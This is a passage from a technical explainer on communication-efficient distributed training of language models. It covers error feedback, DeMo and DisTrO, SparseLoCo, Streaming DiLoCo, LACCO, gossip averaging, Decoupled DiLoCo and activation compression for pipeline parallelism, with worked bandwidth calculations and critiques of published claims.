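After five steps, the participant has sent a total of 1 for a and 1.5 for b. These totals equal the sums of the original gradients, though the information for b arrived late.

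Without error feedback, training can move in the wrong direction. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a quarter of the batches have a gradient of 4 and the rest have −1. The average gradient is 0.25, so the parameter should fall. But a participant that sends only signs sends 1 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Those average −0.5, so the parameter rises.

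In experiments by Vogels and colleagues, rank-2 compression without error feedback reached 75.9% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for PowerSGD, which uses error feedback. Error feedback doesn't account for the whole difference, because the version without it also chose its patterns at random.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with error feedback, plain SGD eventually learns as fast as it would without compression, if each message captures at least a fixed fraction δ of the gradient's squared size. Compression slows only the early part of the run, roughly the first 1/δ² steps. Keeping 64 of every 4,096 numbers makes δ at least 1/64, so this early part could last about 4,000 steps. The proof doesn't cover AdamW or long synchronization intervals, and not every compressor meets its condition. *From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) proves that PowerSGD can fail to converge despite its error feedback,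 and proposes a corrected version.

### Earlier methods

Karimireddy and colleagues trace error feedback to 1-bit SGD, a 2014 method for training speech recognition models. *Deep Gradient Compression* (Lin, 2017) reported that 99.9% of the gradient exchange was redundant. Lin's method compressed gradients by a factor of 270 to 600 without losing accuracy, but it needed several extra techniques, including a warm-up period and separate gradient clipping on each machine. It shrank the gradient of one image classifier from 97 megabytes to 0.35.

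1-bit Adam (2021) adapted error feedback to the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each update by a running average that keeps changing, so a late correction has a different effect than it would have had on time. 1-bit Adam trains normally at first, then freezes that average and sends the momentum as signs. CocktailSGD (2023) combined several compressors to fine-tune language models over 500 Mb/s connections, though it still exchanged data at every step.

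### DeMo and DisTrO

DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization), from the company Nous Research, also communicates at every step, but it compresses momentum instead of gradients. Momentum is a running total of past gradients, and each participant keeps its own.

1. Each participant adds its new gradient to its own momentum.
2. It cuts the momentum for each weight matrix into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns.
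3. It sends the k strongest patterns in each block and subtracts them from its momentum.
4. All participants add up the patterns they receive, reverse the transform, and move each parameter up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of the result.

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that DeMo keeps the strongest patterns, whether coarse or fine. JPEG image compression uses the same transform but mostly discards fine detail.

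The subtraction lets the momentum also serve as an error feedback buffer, so no separate buffer takes up memory. Peng and colleagues found that without the subtraction, training went much worse because participants kept sending nearly the same patterns. Subtracting only a fifth of what participants sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

DeMo may not need the transform. Sarfi and colleagues tested the method without it and got a loss of 2.87, compared with 2.83 for the full method. When they also removed the blocks and selected values from each whole matrix, the loss was 3.48.

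Peng and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model with k = 8 and cut the data each GPU sent per step from 637 megabytes to 7.5 megabytes, a factor of 85, with no loss of accuracy on three benchmarks. With k = 1, each GPU sent about 700 times less data, and accuracy fell only slightly. These comparisons used standard settings for AdamW. When Peng and colleagues tuned AdamW thoroughly, it beat DeMo after the same number of steps.

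Much larger numbers had circulated before that paper came out. In August 2024, *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) presented a related family of optimizers and announced savings of "four to five orders of magnitude". Its one full experiment, on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, showed a factor of 857. The report also gave a range of 1,000 to 3,000, based on preliminary tests, and a figure of 10,000 for fine-tuning only, without showing an experiment. The Decoder's *New DisTrO training method could democratize AI training of large language models* opened with the 10,000 figure.

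Even the factor of 857 depends on a baseline that favors the method. It compares 86.8 megabytes received per GPU at each step with 74.4 gigabytes for ordinary training. The larger figure is exactly 31 times the size of the model's 16-bit gradient, so the baseline apparently assumes that each of the 32 GPUs receives a full gradient from every other one. With a ring all-reduce, each GPU would receive about 4.7 gigabytes, which reduces the saving on received data to a factor of about 54.

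The current version of the DeMo paper claims to reduce the data sent by a factor of up to 85. Nous Research has since shrunk the messages by more than another factor of three by sending only the sign of each pattern. It chose this family of methods for a model with 40 billion parameters.

### SparseLoCo

DiLoCo makes exchanges rare and top-k makes each one small, but simply combining them works badly. When Sarfi and colleagues added top-k and error feedback to DiLoCo on a 178-million-parameter model, sending 3.12% of the numbers, the loss rose from 2.97 to 3.30. They suspect that the outer momentum keeps repeating the few large changes that were sent, until these dominate the later steps.

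SparseLoCo therefore drops the outer momentum. Each replica keeps a list of leftovers, eᵢ, which starts at zero. After H inner steps with AdamW, it computes:

1. Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ
2. sᵢ = Q(Top-k(βeᵢ + Δᵢ))
3. eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ − sᵢ

The first line is DiLoCo's pseudo-gradient. The second adds it to the old leftovers, keeps the largest values and quantizes them (Q) to produce the message sᵢ. The third stores everything the message left out, including the rounding errors. With β = 0.95, old leftovers gradually shrink. The participants then average their messages and subtract α times the average from the shared parameters.

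Error feedback can replace momentum here because the two are updated in nearly the same way. DiLoCo's running total is u ← βu + Δ, and eᵢ follows the same rule except that the replica subtracts whatever it sends. To check that this subtraction does no harm, Sarfi and colleagues gave each replica in DiLoCo its own momentum and deleted the largest 25% of the momentum's entries after every round. The loss was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for ordinary DiLoCo and 2.868 without outer momentum.

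SparseLoCo selects values separately within blocks of 4,096, which are 64-by-64 squares of a weight matrix. Recording a position within a block takes 12 bits instead of 37. When several GPUs share one replica, each can compress its own part of the model. Blocks also prevent a few parts of the model with large values from taking up the whole message.

The main comparison used 512-million-parameter models, eight replicas and an interval of 15 steps. The percentage is the share of numbers that each replica sent.

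| Method | Exchanges | Message size | Total sent per replica | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8 bits | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo sent 30 times less data than DiLoCo, reached a lower loss, and almost matched data parallelism. Its loss advantage over DiLoCo was smaller at two billion parameters, the largest size compared. At that size, with 16 replicas and synchronization every 50 steps, the loss was 2.36 for SparseLoCo, 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for data parallelism.

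Sparse messages also work less well with long intervals. These are the losses for the 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas:

| Interval H | DiLoCo | SparseLoCo, 1.56% | 3.12% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.70 | 2.71 | 2.76 | 2.77 |
| 50 | 2.81 | 2.89 | 2.83 | 2.79 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 100 | 2.87 | 3.02 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 2.85 | 2.82 |

At 15 steps, SparseLoCo beats DiLoCo by sending 1.56% of the numbers. At 100 steps it has to send 12.5%. Messages are then eight times as large and exchanges about seven times as rare, so the replicas send no less in total and end up with a worse model. The savings from long intervals and from sparse messages therefore don't simply multiply. (Sarfi and colleagues suggest that longer training between exchanges changes more of the parameters.)

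The 72-billion-parameter run sent 1.56% every 30 steps. In these tests, sending 1.56% worked better than DiLoCo at an interval of 15 steps and worse at 50, so it isn't clear which method would have produced the better model at 30.

### Two other combinations

LoRDO applies low-rank compression to training with long intervals between synchronizations, mainly to save memory. Low-rank optimizers store AdamW's two running averages for only a limited number of directions. *Lordo* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult with separate replicas. If each replica chooses its own directions, the choice is noisy because it is based only on that replica's small batches. If the replicas all take their directions from the averaged pseudo-gradient, they keep using the same ones, because the pseudo-gradient contains no others. LoRDO uses shared directions and adds some of the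 uncompressed gradient to every inner step to introduce new directions.

Models with 125 million and 720 million parameters trained with LoRDO reached perplexities within 1% of those from data parallelism with a low-rank optimizer, using about a tenth of the communication. But LoRDO's replicas still send the full change in their parameters, plus the compressed running averages, so their messages are no smaller than those of uncompressed DiLoCo.

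In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues (2025) gave each DiLoCo replica its own outer momentum and synchronized only the strongest wave patterns in it, as DeMo does. The rest stays on the replica until it grows large enough to send. With two replicas and an interval of 128 steps, this method sent 14 times less data than DiLoCo and gave a perplexity of 35.48, compared with DiLoCo's 35.35. This is weak evidence, because the language model had only three layers. A second table also gives 36.3 for what seems to be the same run. Sending a quarter as many patterns gave a perplexity below 36.3, which Nedelkoski and colleagues attribute to noise.

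### The payload in the running example

The real run kept 64 values in each block of 4,096, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position.

- Values sent: 72 billion × 64 ÷ 4,096 = 1.125 billion
- Payload: 1.125 billion × 14 bits = 15.75 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes
- Saving: 2,304 billion bits ÷ 15.75 billion bits ≈ 146
- Upload time: 15.75 billion bits ÷ 110 Mb/s ≈ 143 seconds
- Compute utilization: 1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 143) ≈ 89%

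Counting only uploads, a run of 100,000 steps would take 52 days, down from 2.3 years with DiLoCo alone.

Positions now take up six-sevenths of the message. In theory, 7.4 bits per position would be enough, because the order in which a replica lists its values doesn't matter. Sarfi and colleagues built an encoder that comes close to the theoretical limit for similar settings, and they report that it adds negligible computation. Lidin and colleagues found that such encoding added significant overhead, and kept the simple 12-bit positions.

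### Why downloads grow with the number of participants

A ring all-reduce is efficient because the sum of two gradients is the same size as one gradient. Sparse messages grow when they are summed, because participants select different positions. If 20 participants each picked 64 positions at random in a block of 4,096, the sum would fill about 1,100 positions. With quantization, the sum of two rounded values usually isn't one of the available levels. Participants could compress the sum again at every step around the ring, but each compression would add new errors.

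They therefore usually gather all the messages and add them up themselves. PowerSGD is an exception, because its thin tables can be summed as they travel across the network. Vogels and colleagues measured the effect with 16 GPUs on a fast 10 Gb/s network. A step took 312 milliseconds without compression, 239 with rank-2 PowerSGD, and 411 with top-k, although top-k and PowerSGD sent the same amount of data.

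With gathering, each additional participant adds another message for everyone else to download. Peng and colleagues calculate that DeMo with k = 32 and eight participants cuts the data each participant sends by a factor of 128, but the data each receives by only a factor of 16. In the experiment by Nedelkoski and colleagues, going from two replicas to four reduced the saving over DiLoCo from a factor of 14 to a factor of 8.

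Uploads don't have to grow in the same way. In the 72-billion-parameter run, each participant uploaded its message once to cloud storage, and the others downloaded it from there. With 20 participants, each downloads 19 messages, or about 300 billion bits, which takes ten minutes at 500 Mb/s. If the download starts after the upload finishes, utilization falls from 89% to 62%.

These times don't match the 70 seconds per exchange that Lidin and colleagues report. At the speeds they give, the upload alone would take twice that long. Some of the transfer may have happened outside the period they counted, but they don't describe the run in enough detail to tell. Their 94.5% utilization is therefore hard to reconcile with the payload size.

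Gathering also limits the number of participants, because with about 290 of them, each would download as much as in an uncompressed ring all-reduce. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend DeMo for a small number of data centers, with ordinary data parallelism inside each one, so that each data center counts as a single participant.

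## Training while data is in transit, and not waiting for slow sites

Compression shortens each exchange, but in plain DiLoCo the chips still stop until the slowest participant has finished exchanging data. In the running example, participants train for 1,200 seconds and then need about 740 seconds to upload their own messages and download everyone else's. Most of that waiting is avoidable because the connection is idle during the 1,200 seconds of training.

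### Total and peak bandwidth

DiLoCo's replicas exchange data rarely, but each exchange is large. For example, a model might have 10 billion parameters, sent as 32-bit numbers, and synchronize every 100 training steps. If a step takes five seconds, each replica sends 320 billion bits every 500 seconds, an average of 0.64 Gb/s. But to limit the chips' wait to one training step, the link must carry 64 Gb/s, and it is then idle 99% of the time.

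Streaming DiLoCo, Google DeepMind's successor to DiLoCo, brings the peak much closer to the average. Douillard and colleagues made three changes.

Douillard and colleagues began by cutting the model into fragments of three layers and synchronizing the fragments in turn. Each fragment still trains for H steps between its own synchronizations, so the total amount of data sent stays the same. In a model with 24 layers and H = 100, one of the eight fragments synchronizes about every 12 steps, and each transfer is an eighth the size of synchronizing the whole model at once. The layers in a fragment are spread through the model (1, 9 and 17, for example), which gave slightly lower loss and slightly less waiting than grouping neighboring layers. All the layers keep training between synchronizations. When the researchers instead froze the layers that weren't about to synchronize, as a similar method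 called FedPart does, the loss rose from 2.67 to 3.21.

The next change lets the chips compute during the transfer. When a fragment is due:

1. Each replica computes the fragment's pseudo-gradient and starts sending it.
2. It takes τ more inner steps on the whole model, including that fragment.
3. When the average arrives, the replica applies the outer step to the fragment's last synchronized values. Call the result θ′.
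4. It merges θ′ with its current values: θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ′.

With α = 0, the replica discards what the fragment learned during the transfer, and with α = 1, it doesn't use the other replicas' updates. Douillard and colleagues tried 0 and 0.5.

Finally, replicas send each number in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, so every number becomes a power of two. The receiver adds them up in 32-bit precision. Using 4 bits did not measurably raise the loss, even for models with a billion parameters, but setting some of the numbers to zero did.

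Fragments also save memory, because a chip has to hold only three layers' worth of DiLoCo's two extra lists at a time. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 108 layers, the lists then add about 2% to GPU memory use instead of 66%.

### What Streaming DiLoCo achieved

In the simulation by Douillard and colleagues, Streaming DiLoCo reached 95% compute utilization with 1 to 5 Gb/s between sites, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gb/s. Synchronizing the model in fragments raised utilization somewhat, but only computing during the transfer could bring it to 100%. The simulation leaves out the links inside each site.

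They also trained real models, with two replicas and up to four billion parameters. The longest runs used one billion parameters, an interval of 100 steps and an overlap of one step.

| Training tokens | Method | Data exchanged | Hours at 1 Gb/s | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | Data parallelism | 441 TB | 109 | 2.67 |
| 25 billion | Streaming DiLoCo | 1.1 TB | 0.88 | 2.66 |
| 250 billion | Data parallelism | 4,418 TB | 1,097 | 2.45 |
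| 250 billion | Streaming DiLoCo | 11 TB | 8.75 | 2.45 |

Synchronizing less often cuts the data sent by a factor of 100, and using shorter numbers cuts it by another factor of 4, for a total of 400. The run on 250 billion tokens would take 6.75 hours with unlimited bandwidth. At 1 Gb/s, the chips spend 77% of the time computing. The two methods tie on loss. After 250 billion tokens, Streaming DiLoCo was ahead on two of three benchmarks and 2.3 points behind on the third. However, these results are for two replicas, which is the easiest case for any method of this kind.

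### The cost of staleness

If training continues during the transfer, the model has changed by the time the averaged update arrives, so the update no longer quite matches it. An update's staleness is the number of training steps between computing it and applying it.

A model with one parameter shows why late updates are a problem. The parameter starts at 10, its best value is 0, and each update removes 60% of the distance that the participants measured. With fresh updates, the parameter goes 10, 4, 1.6, 0.64. If every update arrives one round late, it goes 10, 10, 4, −2, −4.4, −3.2. The step from 4 to −2 overshoots because the participants measured a distance of 10 and so subtract 6, although the parameter has already moved to 4. In this example, a one-round delay halves the largest stable step, from just under 200% of the measured distance to just under 100%.

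Short delays do little damage to language models. In tests on models with 500 million parameters, Douillard and colleagues found that an overlap of up to ten inner steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. They recommend at most five, because longer overlaps hardly improved utilization in their simulation. The two replicas can also have different delays. When one was fixed at a delay of one step, the other could lag by up to five without much harm, which is useful when sites have different chips.

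Overlapping the transfer of the whole model at once is riskier than overlapping it in fragments. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (June 2026) tried Streaming DiLoCo's overlap without the fragments or the 4-bit numbers, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and an overlap of five steps. Training diverged after about 900 steps with DiLoCo's usual settings and H = 100, and after about 500 steps with Streaming DiLoCo's own settings and H = 30. The researchers concluded that the fragments keep training stable, which makes sense because merging a fragment disturbs only a few layers at a time.

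But they didn't run the version with fragments for comparison, and they used their own implementation of the method, though they checked unclear details with its inventors. Other researchers have delayed updates to the whole model for much longer without divergence, but only on smaller models. So overlap without fragments looks risky at this size, though one group's failed runs don't show that it can't work.

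Fragments have a simpler advantage too. In the running example, hiding the full 740 seconds would take an overlap of 19 steps, far more than the recommended five. With ten fragments, one is due every three steps, or 120 seconds, and its transfer takes about 74 seconds. An overlap of two steps is then enough to keep the GPUs busy all the time. (This assumes that sparse messages work as well in fragments, which is untested here.)

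### Delaying by a whole round, and LACCO

On a slow connection, the transfer may last nearly as long as the training round. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to keep training during a transfer that long.

Delayed DiLoCo applies the average pseudo-gradient from the previous round. Eager DiLoCo does the same, except that each replica replaces its own part of the old average with its newest pseudo-gradient. This makes half of the update fresh with two replicas, but only a sixteenth with 16. Each replica also applies a slightly different update, so the replicas drift apart.

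LACCO (Kopyshevskiy et al., November 2026) keeps two copies of the model, a main copy θ and a lookahead copy φ, and trains them alternately.

1. The replicas train for H steps from θ. Meanwhile, the average pseudo-gradient from φ's last turn arrives.
2. They apply that average to θ. The result becomes the new φ.
3. They train for H steps from the new φ. Meanwhile, the average from θ arrives.
4. They apply the mean of the two averages to θ, which gives the new θ.

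One average is always in transit while the replicas work on the other copy, and all replicas apply the same updates. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues call the method free of staleness, though half of each main update comes from φ, an estimate of θ that the replicas made before all the data had arrived. Starting from an estimate of the current model works much better than starting from an old version.

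| Method | Loss, 500 million parameters, 4 replicas | Loss, 134 million parameters, 16 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (waits for the transfer) | 2.557 | 3.143 |
| LACCO | 2.561 | 3.154 |
| Eager DiLoCo | 2.576 | 3.445 |
| Delayed DiLoCo | 2.675 | 3.353 |

All of these runs synchronized every 30 steps. For the larger model, a full round of staleness raised loss by 0.118, or perplexity by 12.5%, and LACCO avoided almost all of that increase. LACCO does less well with long intervals between synchronizations, perhaps because the two copies drift apart. With the smaller model, four replicas and H = 75, its loss was 3.103, compared with 3.016 for DiLoCo.

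Kopyshevskiy and colleagues also timed the 500-million-parameter model on real hardware. At 0.5 Gb/s, a DiLoCo round took 101 seconds, about half of it waiting, and a LACCO round took 54. LACCO was 1.44 times as fast as DiLoCo at 1 Gb/s, but only 1.07 times as fast at 5 Gb/s. Overlap can at most double the speed, and does so only when the transfer takes exactly as long as the training. On slower links the gain shrinks again. In the running example without compression, overlapping 1,200 seconds of training with a 20,900-second upload would save about 5% of the time, so the messages would still need to be smaller.

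LACCO stores a second set of parameters and optimizer states, though most of it can be kept outside GPU memory. Nobody has published results for LACCO on models above 500 million parameters, and it still waits for the slowest replica.

### Gossip instead of a global exchange

An all-reduce needs every participant, so the slowest link determines its speed, and one broken connection can force everyone to restart it. Gossip methods replace the all-reduce with exchanges between random pairs of participants.

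Suppose four participants hold the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, whose average is 4. In the first round, the participant with 1 pairs with the one holding 5, and the participant with 3 pairs with the one holding 7. Each pair averages its values, so the four now hold 3, 5, 3 and 5. If each participant with 3 then pairs with one holding 5, everyone holds 4. Less lucky pairings take longer, but on average one round of random pairing removes at least half of the disagreement (measured as squared distance from the average). Each participant sends and receives one message per round regardless of the size of the group, so the amount it downloads per round doesn't grow as others join. If a connection fails, that pair misses one exchange and the others carry on.

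The replicas never agree exactly, though. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis Research tried to limit the disagreement with two separate exchanges per round. While the replicas train, they average the parameters each had at the start of the round. At the end of the round, each replica may also average its newest pseudo-gradient with that of one random partner, and the chips wait for this exchange. The outer step then applies the pseudo-gradient to the averaged parameters. No update is late, because each replica takes its latest outer step before it starts training again. But the replicas start from slightly different points, which adds noise.

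They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs with H = 100 and no compression, and simulated the utilization.

| Method | Perplexity after 30 billion tokens | Utilization at 100 Mb/s | Utilization at 200 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 14.85 | 1% | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
| Pairs only, for both exchanges | 15.83 | 49% | 66% |
| Global average in the background, no waiting | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |
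| Global average in the background, then pairs | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |

At 200 Mb/s, training on a trillion tokens would take 16 weeks with only the background average, compared with 29 weeks with DiLoCo, but perplexity would be 2.5% higher. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for anyone with a slow connection. The fastest version still uses a global average, so it depends on every participant, but it has a whole round to finish the average, so delays and retries matter much less.

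The savings from purely pairwise gossip would matter most in large groups, but its results get worse as the group grows because updates take longer to reach every replica. With 16 replicas and the same total batch size, its perplexity after 10 billion tokens was 22.24, compared with 19.99 for DiLoCo. With eight replicas, the figures were 19.37 and 18.65.

An older gossip method, NoLoCo, did worse still. In tests by Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, it diverged with DiLoCo's settings and reached a perplexity of 22.65 with its own. They didn't test NoLoCo in full, because they left out the component that reshuffles the connections between pipeline stages.

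### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo keeps a central exchange but doesn't wait for every group of chips to take part. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into independent groups called learners. Each learner trains its own replica of the model, using ordinary data parallelism within the group. Learners send fragments of their parameters to a central synchronizer, the "syncer", and don't normally communicate with each other. The syncer runs on ordinary processors because these rarely fail.

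The model has 24 fragments and H is 24, so one fragment is due at every step. The overlap is two steps.

1. After each inner step, a learner reports to the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since each fragment's last update.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one.
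3. It then waits a little longer for others. This is the grace window.
4. It collects the fragment from every learner that has reported, combines the changes and takes the outer step.
5. It sends the new fragment to all learners. Each one overwrites its own copy and continues.

The grace window uses otherwise idle time to include slower learners, without holding anyone up. A new fragment must be back within two training steps, so the spare time is 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize). If a step takes 5 seconds, the quorum arrives after 3 and synchronizing takes 2, there are 5 seconds to spare, and the syncer can use most of them for the grace window.

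Each learner is weighted by its number of tokens multiplied by its tokens per step, so learners that did more work count for more. Suppose learner A took 24 steps of a million tokens each. Learner B lost half its chips and took 24 steps of half a million, and learner C was offline half the time and took 12 steps of a million. Their weights are in the ratio 24 : 6 : 12. B and C processed the same amount of text, but B counts half as much as C because it spread that text over more steps, which made each of its gradients noisier.

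Douillard, Rush and colleagues also changed how the learners' pseudo-gradients are averaged. They found that these are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a plain average of eight is only about 35% as long as each one (1/√8), and a plain average of 16 is only 25% as long. Adding learners therefore shrinks the outer step. To correct this, they average the lengths and the directions separately. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6.

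The grace window turned out to be essential in a test with a two-billion-parameter model, trained on eight learners using two generations of Google's TPU chips. The slowest learner was 18% behind the fastest, and the test added another 10% of random variation.

| Rule | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Quorum of one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
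| Quorum of one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Goodput is the share of allocated chip time that goes into useful training steps. Without the window, the syncer usually merged in one learner at a time, so the chips were always busy but the model learned much less.

A learner that drops out for a short time resumes with its old parameters, and the regular stream of fragments brings it up to date. After a longer failure, it copies the parameters and optimizer state from a healthy learner while the others keep training. It stores the fragments that arrive during the copy and applies them afterward. New learners can join in the same way. In one test, 12 temporary learners joined four permanent ones for part of the run, and training finished in 62% of the time the four would have needed alone. Data parallelism with the same extra chips needed 80%, because all training had to stop while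 the added chips received the model.

One drawback is that no two runs are the same, because the result depends on which learners report in time. The system logs every such event so that engineers can replay a run exactly.

### Simulated failures

Chips fail often in large clusters. Douillard, Rush and colleagues assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, which means a failure every 26 seconds in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. They simulated the goodput of three kinds of system. Rigid data parallelism stops whenever a chip fails. Elastic data parallelism drops the affected group of chips and adds it back after repair, but the whole cluster pauses each time it shrinks or regrows. In Decoupled DiLoCo, only the affected learner pauses.

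| Simulated chips | Rigid data parallelism | Elastic data parallelism | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Each learner behaves like a separate small cluster. Eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total have the same goodput, 88%, as one elastic cluster with 150,000 chips.

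Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), charts useful work at 88% for the new system and 27% for rigid data parallelism. Google already had elastic training, which reaches 58% and is the fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the new system gets about 1.5 times as much useful work from the same chips, instead of more than three times. The failure rate also matters a great deal, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues describe their numbers as arbitrary. At 150,000 chips, eight learners gain only ten percentage points over elastic training.

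The real experiments used thousands of chips, not millions. To see how failures would affect a model, Douillard, Rush and colleagues replayed the simulated failures during training and shrank the batches to match. A model with five billion parameters performed about as well as one trained with elastic data parallelism.

### Runs across long distances

Decoupled DiLoCo keeps the bandwidth savings of Streaming DiLoCo. For the five-billion-parameter model on eight sites with one-second steps, 95% utilization requires 198 Gb/s with data parallelism, 3.3 Gb/s with Decoupled DiLoCo at 16 bits per number, and 0.84 Gb/s at 4 bits. These figures are simulated, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues found in real training that 4 bits are enough. The loss rose by 0.09% with 4 bits and by 32% with 2 bits. SparseLoCo works with 2 bits, perhaps because its error feedback also corrects rounding errors.

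They then trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, with one learner in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. According to Douillard, the connections between regions provided 2 to 5 Gb/s. At 16 bits per number, an average fragment of this model is 8 billion bits, which takes 1.6 to 4 seconds to send. Synchronization fitted within one training step, and the run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center.

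Douillard also reports that the run was more than 20 times faster than "conventional synchronization methods". That figure is a poor guide to what a company would gain, because any company planning a data-parallel run would reserve extra bandwidth for it, and nobody had done so here. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat contrived". The better evidence is that spreading the learners over four regions barely slowed the run.

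In November 2026, the company Core Automation reported a run over a much greater distance, on two clusters about 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometers) apart with 25 Gb/s between them. Light in fiber takes at least 72 milliseconds to travel that far. Sending a whole 12-billion-parameter model over such a link at 16 bits per number would take 7.7 seconds, about a hundred times as long, so even at this distance bandwidth is a tighter limit than latency.

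## Splitting a model that no single participant can hold

Every method described so far requires each site to hold a full replica, so the smallest site limits the size of the model. Training a larger model requires splitting the replica across sites, which must then exchange data within every training step.

### How much memory a replica takes

Training with AdamW requires storing four numbers for each parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient and the optimizer's two running averages. At 32 bits each, they take up 16 bytes. DiLoCo's two extra lists add 8 bytes per parameter, though these can stay in ordinary memory outside the GPU.

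| Parameters | Training state | DiLoCo's extra lists | Smallest machine that holds the training state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | One gaming GPU (24 GB) |
| 8 billion | 128 GB | 64 GB | Server with eight 80 GB GPUs (640 GB) |
| 72 billion | 1,152 GB | 576 GB | Server with eight B200 GPUs (about 1,440 GB) |
| 107 billion | 1,712 GB | 856 GB | None of these |
| 671 billion | 10,736 GB | 5,368 GB | None of these |

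By this rule, a 24 GB gaming GPU can train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a server with eight B200s (NVIDIA's Blackwell data center GPU) can train one of at most 90 billion. The participants in the running example needed their large servers for their memory as well as their speed.

The real limits are lower, because the activations of the current batch also take up memory. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* that DiLoCo used 55 GB per GPU for a model with 2.1 billion parameters, while the rule gives 34 GB. Engineers can save some memory by storing numbers in fewer bits or by using Muon instead of AdamW. But even at one byte per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model needs three times as much memory as the gaming GPU has.

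### The traffic between stages

Pipeline parallelism solves the memory problem because each participant holds only a few layers (a "stage"). A full replica can train alone for 500 steps, but a stage needs activations from one neighbor and gradients from the other for every batch, so it can't communicate less often.

Suppose a group of smaller machines had shared each replica in the running example. The model has a width of 8,192, and each replica processes about 393,000 tokens per step.

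- Activations sent forward: 393,000 × 8,192 × 32 bits ≈ 103 billion bits
- Gradients sent back: another 103 billion bits
- Upload time for a middle stage: 206 billion bits ÷ 110 Mb/s ≈ 1,870 seconds

The original servers needed 40 seconds to compute a step. Over a round of 30 steps, a middle stage would upload 6.2 trillion bits, which is 2.7 times the size of the entire model's uncompressed pseudo-gradient.

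Activations are also harder to compress than gradients. Error feedback doesn't help, because the next stage has already computed with the inaccurate activations by the time a correction arrives. Each boundary then adds more error. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Subspace Networks* that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers. When they compressed activations by a factor of 100 with top-k or low-rank methods, the model failed to converge.

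SWARM, the 2023 system behind the square-cube law, relied mainly on wide layers to keep traffic manageable. It also used random routing, in which several machines hold each stage and every batch takes its own path through them. Faster machines get more batches, and if a machine disappears, its batch goes to another with the same layers. Ryabinin and colleagues used SWARM to train a model on cloud GPUs connected at less than 200 Mb/s. The model had one billion parameters but reused them across layers, so it needed about as much computation as a model with 13 billion. According to *ResBM* (2026), SWARM's compression shrank activations by a factor of only 2 to 4.

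### Confining activations to a subspace

Ramasinghe and colleagues at the company Pluralis changed the model so that its activations are easy to compress. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running sum, and each stage passes this sum to the next. For each token, the sum starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up.

For example, suppose a model has a width of 3 and every layer may add only multiples of (1, 2, 2). A token's embedding is (5, 1, 0). The first layer adds 3 × (1, 2, 2) and the second adds −1 × (1, 2, 2), so the sum is (7, 5, 4). The sender subtracts the embedding, which leaves (2, 4, 4), or 2 × (1, 2, 2), and transmits only the number 2. The receiver has the same table of embeddings, so it looks up (5, 1, 0), adds 2 × (1, 2, 2) and gets exactly (7, 5, 4).

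The real method allows 40 directions in a model with a width of 4,096, so each token takes 40 numbers instead of 4,096, about 100 times fewer. These 40 directions span the "subspace". The gradients sent back shrink by the same factor, because only the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace can affect the earlier layers. For the same reason, the trainable part of the embeddings has to stay in the subspace, while the rest of the table is fixed from the start.

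The compression works only if each layer's output stays inside the subspace. Pluralis later adopted a design that rescales each layer's output, with a separate learned factor for each number. Snewin explains in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that this pushed the output out of the subspace and broke the compression. Pluralis fixed this by freezing all the factors at one constant value.

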